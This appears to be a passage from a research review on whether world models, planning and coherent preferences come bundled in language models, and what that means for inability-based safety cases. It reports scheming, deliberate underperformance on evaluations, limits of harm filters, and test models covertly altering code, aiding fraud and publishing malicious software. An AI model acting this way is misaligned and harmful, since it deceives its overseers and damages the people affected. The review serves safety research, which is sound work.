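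Tak and colleagues also made Qwen3's choices slightly less consistent with the axioms by steering it toward emotions. They did this either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by pushing the model's activations toward it, and stronger steering had a larger effect. A prompt that described fear made the model refuse almost every gamble, while pushing its activations toward fear had a milder effect that still depended on the odds. They didn't test planning, so their results can't show whether a model steered toward fear also plans worse.

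### Retraining preferences directly

If preferences and planning depend on the same mechanisms, retraining a model's preferences should also affect its planning. Two studies have retrained models' preferences, but neither tested whether planning changed.

Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B to share the preferences of a citizen assembly, a group of randomly selected people who deliberate on public questions. They used a language model to simulate the assembly, with citizen profiles drawn from US census data, and collected its choices between pairs of outcomes. They then fine-tuned Llama to choose each outcome as often as the assembly did. On test questions, Llama's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell visibly.

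They also checked how often the model's answers to open questions named the option with the highest utility. This fell from 36.6% before retraining to 30.0% afterward, which they describe as mostly preserved. That is fair if the open answers changed to match the new preferences. But some options would have ranked first both before and after retraining, and these would keep the figure up even if retraining had affected only forced choices. The reported results for the retrained model don't cover planning or world modeling.

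In the other study, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, economists Buchanan and Foster (2026) argue that a model can reason well without choosing coherently, because trade-offs, unlike factual questions, have no right answer. They had 12 models choose between investment portfolios without reasoning first. The models always preferred a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk, and their choices rarely formed cycles. However, adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the others often changed the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other.

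The larger models scored worse at ignoring the third option. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama 3.1 scored 0.92 with 8 billion weights and 0.76 with 70 billion, and Qwen3 scored 0.64 with 8 billion and 0.32 with 14 billion. This is the opposite of what we would expect if coherence simply rose with size. But the larger model in each pair also had stronger preferences, so there was more for the third option to disturb, whereas Llama 3.1 8B barely distinguished between portfolios at all.

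Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk. They valued a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 12% and 40%. The second is better if β is below about 0.0016 and worse if β is above it. The researchers set β to 0.0001 in one version of the model and 0.0045 in another, so the two versions should make opposite choices here. On portfolios that were not in the training data, the fitted values were 0.000087 and 0.00456, close to both targets. The original model had been more risk averse than either, at about 0.009.

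| Consistency check (1 is perfect) | Original | Trained to β = 0.0001 | Trained to β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one of the listed answers | 0.902 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Treats identical options alike | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Avoids cycles | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Ignores a worse third option | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

Training the model to be nearly indifferent to risk improved all four of these checks. Training it to be more risk averse improved only the first two and made the others worse. The content of a preference and its coherence can therefore change independently, even when the same procedure changes both. As with the citizen assembly, the tests on the retrained models measured only preferences, not planning or state tracking. If planning and state tracking had stayed the same, it would have been good evidence that they use separate machinery from preferences.

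### Does planning fail because the world model fails?

Dependence might also be one-way, with planning needing an accurate world model but not the reverse. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) looked for evidence of this in the order of agents' failures.

The researchers built three simulated environments. In the first, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers; in the second, it finds its way through locked doors; and in the third, it uses software tools that depend on one another's outputs. At each step, the language model read a written record of the current state and chose an action, and a separate call to the same model then updated the record. The simulator tracked the true state, so the researchers could check the record at every step.

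The state counted as lost when the record's average accuracy over the last few steps fell below half. An action counted as a failure if it was impossible, such as going through a locked door without the key. Near the difficulty where success collapsed, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini lost the state first in 71% to 78% of the failed runs that showed both problems, depending on the model and environment. Both problems appeared in the same step in 22% to 26% of these runs, and the action failed first in at most 3%. The record was 79% to 88% accurate three steps before the first impossible action and 37% to 46% accurate when it happened.

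This is evidence that planning depends on tracking the state, but the design builds in some of that dependence because the agent chooses its actions by reading the record. The test also counts an action as a failure only if it is impossible. An agent that wandered from room to room without making progress would pass, so planning could have deteriorated well before the first recorded failure.

The timing is less certain than it looks. Song and Cai report that the state was typically lost two steps before the first impossible action. This means the record's recent average must have fallen below 50% by then in at least half of the runs, yet its average accuracy across runs was still 63% to 73%. Both figures can be correct only if the record was nearly perfect in the other runs or had recovered in some of the runs where it had fallen.

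A gradual loss of accuracy per step can also produce the sudden collapse, without anything like a phase transition. If a task takes 40 steps and every step must be right, an agent that is 99% accurate per step succeeds 67% of the time. At 95% accuracy it succeeds 13% of the time, and at 90% only 1%.

The puzzle size at which models failed did not simply follow their general capability. Llama 3 70B failed at a size of about 10, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 14, GPT-4o at 16 and GPT-4o mini at 19, where size counts the rooms, containers and objects to track. GPT-4o mini handled larger puzzles than GPT-4o, which is a bigger model, and Haiku, which is much newer.

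To show that a bad record causes bad actions, researchers would need to correct the record and see whether the actions improve. Two experiments come close to doing this, and neither found much effect. In one test, Haznitrama and colleagues had models search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes they had already ruled out. Automatic notes that restated the current state at every turn didn't significantly improve the models' scores. Guo and colleagues restored agents to earlier points in 38 banking cases and damaged or repaired what they had written about the state, the plan or the next action. In most groups of cases, the final score didn't change on average, but every group covered fewer than five tasks.

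These results may differ from Song and Cai's because the models searching for tokens already had the full history of their moves, so the notes added no information. An agent that relies on a written record has less chance to detect errors in it.

| Pair | Best evidence for bundling | Best evidence against bundling |
|---|---|---|
| World model and planning | Success at varied multi-step goals requires a world model, given the assumptions of Richens and colleagues. One Sokoban network uses the same weights for both. Agents usually lose track of the state before they try something impossible (Song and Cai). | A taxi network found excellent routes without a coherent map. Agents managing an importer's stock identified most hidden problems but often ordered badly. |
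| World model and coherent preferences | More capable models value uncertain events more consistently (Mazeika and colleagues), although better predictions alone could explain this. | A weather model predicts well and has no preferences. |
| Planning and coherent preferences | Both tend to improve with capability, and reasoning improves both (Tak and colleagues; Ajayi and colleagues), though in separate studies. | The Sokoban network plans many steps ahead with one fixed goal and no wider preferences. In two families, the larger model was worse at ignoring an irrelevant option (Buchanan and Foster). |

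## Can a safety case rely on one ingredient being absent?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before they have better evidence on how the ingredients vary together, and many of their safety arguments depend on the model lacking something. For example, a chess program can't empty a bank account because it can only output chess moves, so developers can rule this out without studying the program's preferences.

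A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. An inability argument is the part meant to show that the system lacks an ability it would need to cause a given harm. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues noted that developers had so far relied mainly on inability arguments.

### How an inability argument works

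Balesni and colleagues are concerned with scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. They break the risk into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

An inability argument is meant to show that the first or last factor is small. The middle factor depends on the model's goals, and Balesni and colleagues consider the science of those goals too young to be the main support for a safety case.

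Suppose the worry is that an AI that manages a company's accounts might divert money over several months. Evaluators would list the abilities this requires, write tasks that test each one, run the model on them and combine the results. Their argument would then rest on four assumptions:

- The list of abilities is complete. If evaluators test bookkeeping and planning but forget persuasion, they may miss a route to the same harm.
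- The tests cover everything on the list, or else poor results on some abilities reliably predict poor results on the rest.
- The tests are realistic. A model that fails with ten invented invoices might succeed with a real company's records and months to study them.
- The tests draw out the model's full ability. A low score could also come from a poor prompt, a missing tool or a model that underperformed on purpose.

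Balesni and colleagues concede that their arguments rely on many assumptions that nobody had yet confidently met, and they expect meeting them to get harder as models take on more complex work.

Evaluators can sometimes rule out a capability without testing for it if they know enough about how a system works. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, could not process audio because its developers gave it no way to do so. This reasoning is less reliable for more autonomous systems, which might obtain a tool that nobody meant them to have.

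### Why bundling changes the arithmetic

Diverting the money might require a good model of the company, long-range planning and a settled goal of taking the money. Suppose evaluators put the chance that the AI has each of these at 0.1. The chance that it has all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 if they are independent, but 0.1 if they always come together. Evaluators who multiply the three numbers without checking for bundling could therefore underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

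The error can be nearly as large when the ingredients are correlated but don't cause one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI is much more capable than it seems. If it is, it has each ingredient with probability 0.82, and if it isn't, with probability 0.02. Each ingredient still has an overall probability of 0.1, but the chance of all three is now about 0.055. The ingredients in this example are linked only through general capability, which is the type of bundling with the best evidence behind it.

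The formula of Balesni and colleagues allows for dependence between its factors, because each factor after the first is conditional on the one before. But those conditional factors are hard to estimate. "Will scheme, if it can" applies to models that are able to scheme, and much of the available evidence comes from models that probably weren't. If goals become more stable as abilities grow, estimates of this factor based on the good behavior of weaker models would be too low.

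Tests can also fail for the same reason. A prompt that hides a model's planning ability may hide its knowledge too, so three negative results can be weaker evidence of absence than they appear. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises a similar question about whether several safety techniques would fail independently or all at once.

The evidence doesn't support a safety case that rules out coherent preferences by showing that a model plans badly. That argument would work if coherent preferences never appeared without strong planning. But utility functions fit the choices of Qwen3.5-9B about as well as those of larger models, which presumably plan better.

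### Can evaluators show that an ingredient is missing?

Under the assumptions of Richens and colleagues, an agent needs a world model to succeed at varied multi-step goals, so a useful agent probably has some sort of world model. A safety case could therefore claim only that the agent lacks particular knowledge, such as how a company approves payments. Tests can support this claim, but their format can change the result, as it did in tests of how well the Olmo 3 models track state.

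A gap in an AI's knowledge may not last, since targeted training improved a Qwen model's predictions more than a large increase in size did. Such a gap also prevents only some harms. An AI that misunderstands a payment system is less able to defraud it, but more likely to pay the wrong supplier.

A test can greatly understate a model's ability to plan. GPT-5.4 did badly by itself on one set of planning problems but scored far higher when it could pass them to a classical planner. Weak planning can also disappear quickly. GPT-5 solved about ten times as many competition problems as GPT-4.1, which came out in the same year. Because some abilities appear abruptly, Balesni and colleagues suggest repeating tests at regular steps in general capability.

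A developer might make the narrower claim that a model can't plan far ahead without writing the plan down. That claim fits the results on latent planning fairly well, but visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing.

Having coherent preferences isn't an ability, unlike planning and world modeling. When a model tries its best and fails a planning test, evaluators learn something about its limits, but good behavior doesn't show them that it has no harmful goal. Bellot and colleagues proved that an agent's behavior in familiar environments isn't always enough to predict what it would do in a new one. Scattered mistakes on exam questions are also weak evidence about a model's goals.

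A developer could argue instead that a model's preferences are too weak to matter, since they have had little effect on how hard models work. Even if that is true now, the next round of post-training could change it. Buchanan and Foster used fine-tuning alone to give a small model either of two very different attitudes to risk.

| Missing ingredient | Can tests show it? | Would it last through the next training run? | Would it prevent harm? |
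|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate world model | Partly, for specific knowledge | Not reliably, since targeted training can fill the gap | It would hinder deliberate, complex harm but make accidents more likely |
| Strong planning | Only if the tests use the model's best setup | Doubtful, given the rapid gains since 2025 | It would hinder harm that takes many steps, but not harm that takes one |
| Coherent preferences | Not by good behavior alone | Unknown, since post-training can change preferences | It would hinder sustained pursuit of the model's own goals, but not of a user's |

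The absence of coherent preferences would still help. Balesni and colleagues believe the most worrying scheming would involve goals that stay the same across conversations. A model without consistent goals might scheme in one deployment but not another, so the threat would be more local and easier to deal with.

### Supplying the missing ingredient from outside

The table describes models, but people use models as parts of larger systems. A user can type in a goal. Scaffolding can supply memory and tools, a few lines of code can track a state that the network would lose, and a classical planner can do the planning, as it did for GPT-5.4. Balesni and colleagues add that a person or another AI could fine-tune a model to carry out a harmful plan that it would never have come up with.

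Suppose a model has the knowledge and planning ability to cause some harm. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that it has a harmful goal of its own and, independently, a 30% chance that a user gives it one. The chance that it has a harmful goal is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. Proving that the model has no goals of its own would reduce this only to 30%.

That proof might still be useful, because the two sources of goals create different risks. A model with its own harmful goal might resist its developers, while a model pursuing a malicious user's goal is being misused. An inability argument therefore has to specify both the harm and the complete system, including the tools and the people who can give it instructions. The argument may stop being valid when a customer connects the model to new software, even if the weights haven't changed.

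### Designing an AI without goals

Developers could try to leave an ingredient out on purpose instead of testing whether training happened to omit it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, which is based on this idea.

They describe three pillars of agency. Affordances are the means of acting on the world. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Goal-directedness, in their sense, means preferring one outcome to another. This is closer to having preferences than to the share of ability that Everitt and colleagues measure. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they discuss, and that removing any one would prevent most types of loss of control.

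Because agency comes in degrees, the Scientist AI proposal limits two pillars of agency, goals and available actions, for added safety. The system would have no goals, and its only actions would be to estimate probabilities. One component would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicted that an action would cause a disaster, the system would report about a 50% chance of disaster. An ordinary network might settle on either theory and report its prediction with confidence.

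Scientist AI would have an excellent world model and no preferences. This combination is clearly possible, since weather models already have it on a small scale. Planning is harder to exclude. A system has to work out good strategies to predict what a skilled strategist will do, so it would need something like planning ability even if it never used it for a goal of its own. The proposal therefore depends on planning and preferences being separable in practice, which nobody has tested directly.

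Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could supply what the design leaves out by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to achieve a goal, then having other software carry out the answers. They would use Scientist AI itself to judge whether a question or answer was too dangerous, but stress that technical measures would not be enough without laws and international agreements.

### Can intelligence be separated from judgment?

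Scientist AI is also meant to check what other AI agents propose to do. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues argue that such checks have basic limits. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, they prove that for some language models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Roughly, this is because the model can work out something that the filter doesn't have time to.

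They also consider filters that check a model's answers. They show that for any language model, there could be an altered version that gives answers harmful by some standard, which no efficient filter could tell apart from the original's answers. This is true even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

These results pose a problem for using Scientist AI to check an untrusted agent. If Scientist AI is less capable than the agent, it can't reliably catch every harmful request. If it is equally capable, as Bengio and colleagues recommend, Ball and colleagues see no clear reason to use the untrusted agent at all. They add that sometimes the only way to find out how harmful an action is may be to take it, so judging harm may itself require some agency.

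The proofs show that no filter can work for every possible model, but not how often a filter would fail with models that developers actually train. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs are contrived, but say that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. This is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, though an imperfect filter could still prevent a lot of harm.

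The second half of the dilemma is less convincing, because predicting and acting are different jobs. A bank still needs traders even if its risk officers are just as clever. However, running two equally large AI systems could be expensive, and a developer in a hurry might be tempted to leave out the one that only checks.

### The 2026 safety case for Scientist AI

In July 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, released a formal safety case for part of the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) covers the Predictor, the component that estimates probabilities. Any agency the wider system needs would come from separate software with explicit rules that people can inspect. This partly answers the objection about untrusted agents, since the system wouldn't need an untrusted agent.

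The Predictor would learn to distinguish a claim from a fact. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), it would treat a company's statement that its product is safe as evidence that the company said so, and would leave open whether the product is safe. The Predictor is meant to explain what people write without taking on their goals. Training would also never reward it for what happens after people use its predictions.

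Bengio and colleagues express this lack of preferences as a mathematical condition. Roughly, if two possible futures are equivalent apart from their labels, swapping them must not change how the Predictor behaves. They illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. Within certain limits, forecasts are self-fulfilling, so announcing a 60% chance of "up" makes the chance 60%.

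A system that wanted the number to reach 5 would push it up from both 3 and −3. The condition forbids this because up and down are mirror images. If the Predictor announces a 60% chance of "up" at 3, it must announce a 40% chance at −3. But the condition doesn't stop it from steering the number toward 0, because pushing down from 3 and up from −3 is symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the condition would be difficult to verify by observing a system's behavior.

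Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of possible Predictors that meet the training objective equally well, before training favors some over others. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

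The result is only as good as the reasons for thinking that C and R are small. R might well be tiny for harms that require many coordinated false answers. C is harder to judge, because training produces networks that would be very rare by chance. Almost no random network can predict anything, but trained ones can. Bengio and colleagues reply that training would not directly favor a dangerous Predictor over an equally accurate safe one, because it does not take into account the consequences of their answers.

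That seems plausible, but an indirect reason could be enough. The networks that learn most easily to predict people may also tend to acquire some of those people's aims. If predicting goals and having goals rely on shared machinery, C could be large even though nobody rewarded the system for having goals. Experiments on partly trained Predictors could provide evidence about this, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the theory's assumptions.

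The safety case also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the system, honest mistakes, interactions among several Predictors, or agents that people build on top of one. Because it excludes trick questions, it doesn't address the theorem of Ball and colleagues about harmful requests. The method for separating claims from facts is so far a set of requirements rather than a finished algorithm.

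A system without preferences also can't avoid affecting the world. Suppose someone asks it whether a bank will fail. If it answers 90%, customers may panic and withdraw their money, and the bank will probably fail. If it answers 5%, they may stay calm and the bank may survive. Either answer could turn out to be accurate because of how people react to it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes answering with a set of values so that the system doesn't have to pick one. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to explicit rules in the surrounding software, so the people who write those rules would be making a decision about the bank.

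Scientist AI has also gained money and computing power. LawZero reports a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero said would be essential for training and testing the main components at scale, which suggests that much of this work still lay ahead. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also describes agentic extensions as a direction of LawZero's current research. These would restore some of the agency that the original design removed, and the present safety case doesn't cover them.

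### What developers claim about their own models

Developers of ordinary language models can't claim to have designed their models to have no goals. In a 2025 pilot risk report, for example, Anthropic instead based its case for Claude Opus 4 on two missing ingredients. It was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and equally confident that the model couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection.

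The claim about ability gave strong reassurance only about harms that require long and reliable work. It also became outdated quickly. Anthropic (2025) applied the argument to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which were already available when the report came out.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low, but did not agree that Anthropic had ruled out "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. If a model can do harm by something like instinct, its weakness at long, deliberate planning is less reassuring.

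Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, meaning goals that would motivate it consistently across a wide range of ordinary interactions. It also argued that the model was unreliable on complex tasks and had limited ability to reason without showing its reasoning. It rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

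According to METR (2026), Anthropic claimed that any model it trained by its standard practices in the near future would be "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous coherent goals. Unlike a test result for one model, this claim is meant to apply to models that haven't been trained yet. Anthropic supports it partly by pointing out that researchers have found it difficult to produce coherently misaligned models even on purpose. That is relevant evidence, but a goal that is hard to instill by fine-tuning might still develop during much longer training.

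The February report also considered whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic judged the model far from fully automating it and rated the resulting risk "very low". In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR questioned the value of a survey Anthropic had used, and pointed out that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. In the terms of Balesni and colleagues, Anthropic had tested for an ability that the harm might not require.

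In April 2026, Anthropic again reported no dangerous coherent goals, this time in Claude Mythos Preview. It still judged the risk higher than for earlier models, because Mythos was more capable and worked more autonomously. Anthropic had also seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks.

By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Arguing that a model is safe because it lacks some ability requires tests that only a dangerous model would pass. Once models pass all the available tests, developers have to write harder ones or find another argument.

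Outside scrutiny of these arguments also depends partly on the developer. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August report but had not yet done so.

Anthropic's claim about coherent goals hardly changed between the pilot report and the update on Mythos Preview, but its claim about limited ability became harder to defend. If this continues, the safety case will rely more on the absence of harmful preferences, which is the hardest of the three absences to demonstrate.

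### Harm without coherent preferences

Even a convincing demonstration that a model lacks coherent preferences would rule out only one of the three reasons Anthropic's February report lists for why a model might cause serious harm. A model needs coherent preferences to pursue a dangerous goal persistently, but not to pursue one only in some situations or to make an innocent mistake when the stakes are high.

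Simulations show that a model can act harmfully in a particular situation even if no one has found a goal that it pursues everywhere. In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described leading models secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabeling transcripts to influence what happened later. The researchers built these scenarios to look for failures, so the cases don't show how common such behavior is in ordinary use.

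In AISI's cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish malicious software in a real public repository. Anthropic reports that the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. The model still took offensive actions when Anthropic replayed the situation with clearer signs that it was real, so a poor world model does not seem to fully explain the behavior.

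Mythos 5 could have acted as described here without having a lasting goal of its own. It had a task from its testers, enough ability to keep working on it, and too little regard for the people it might harm. A safety case that showed only that the model had no coherent harmful goals would not have ruled out this behavior.

Occasional failures matter more when a model is widely used. If a model did something harmful in one task out of 100,000, for no consistent reason, and people gave it a million tasks a day, it would cause harm about ten times a day. The lack of a common goal behind those actions would offer some protection against a theft that takes months to carry out, but none against a single mistake that deletes a hospital's only copy of its records.
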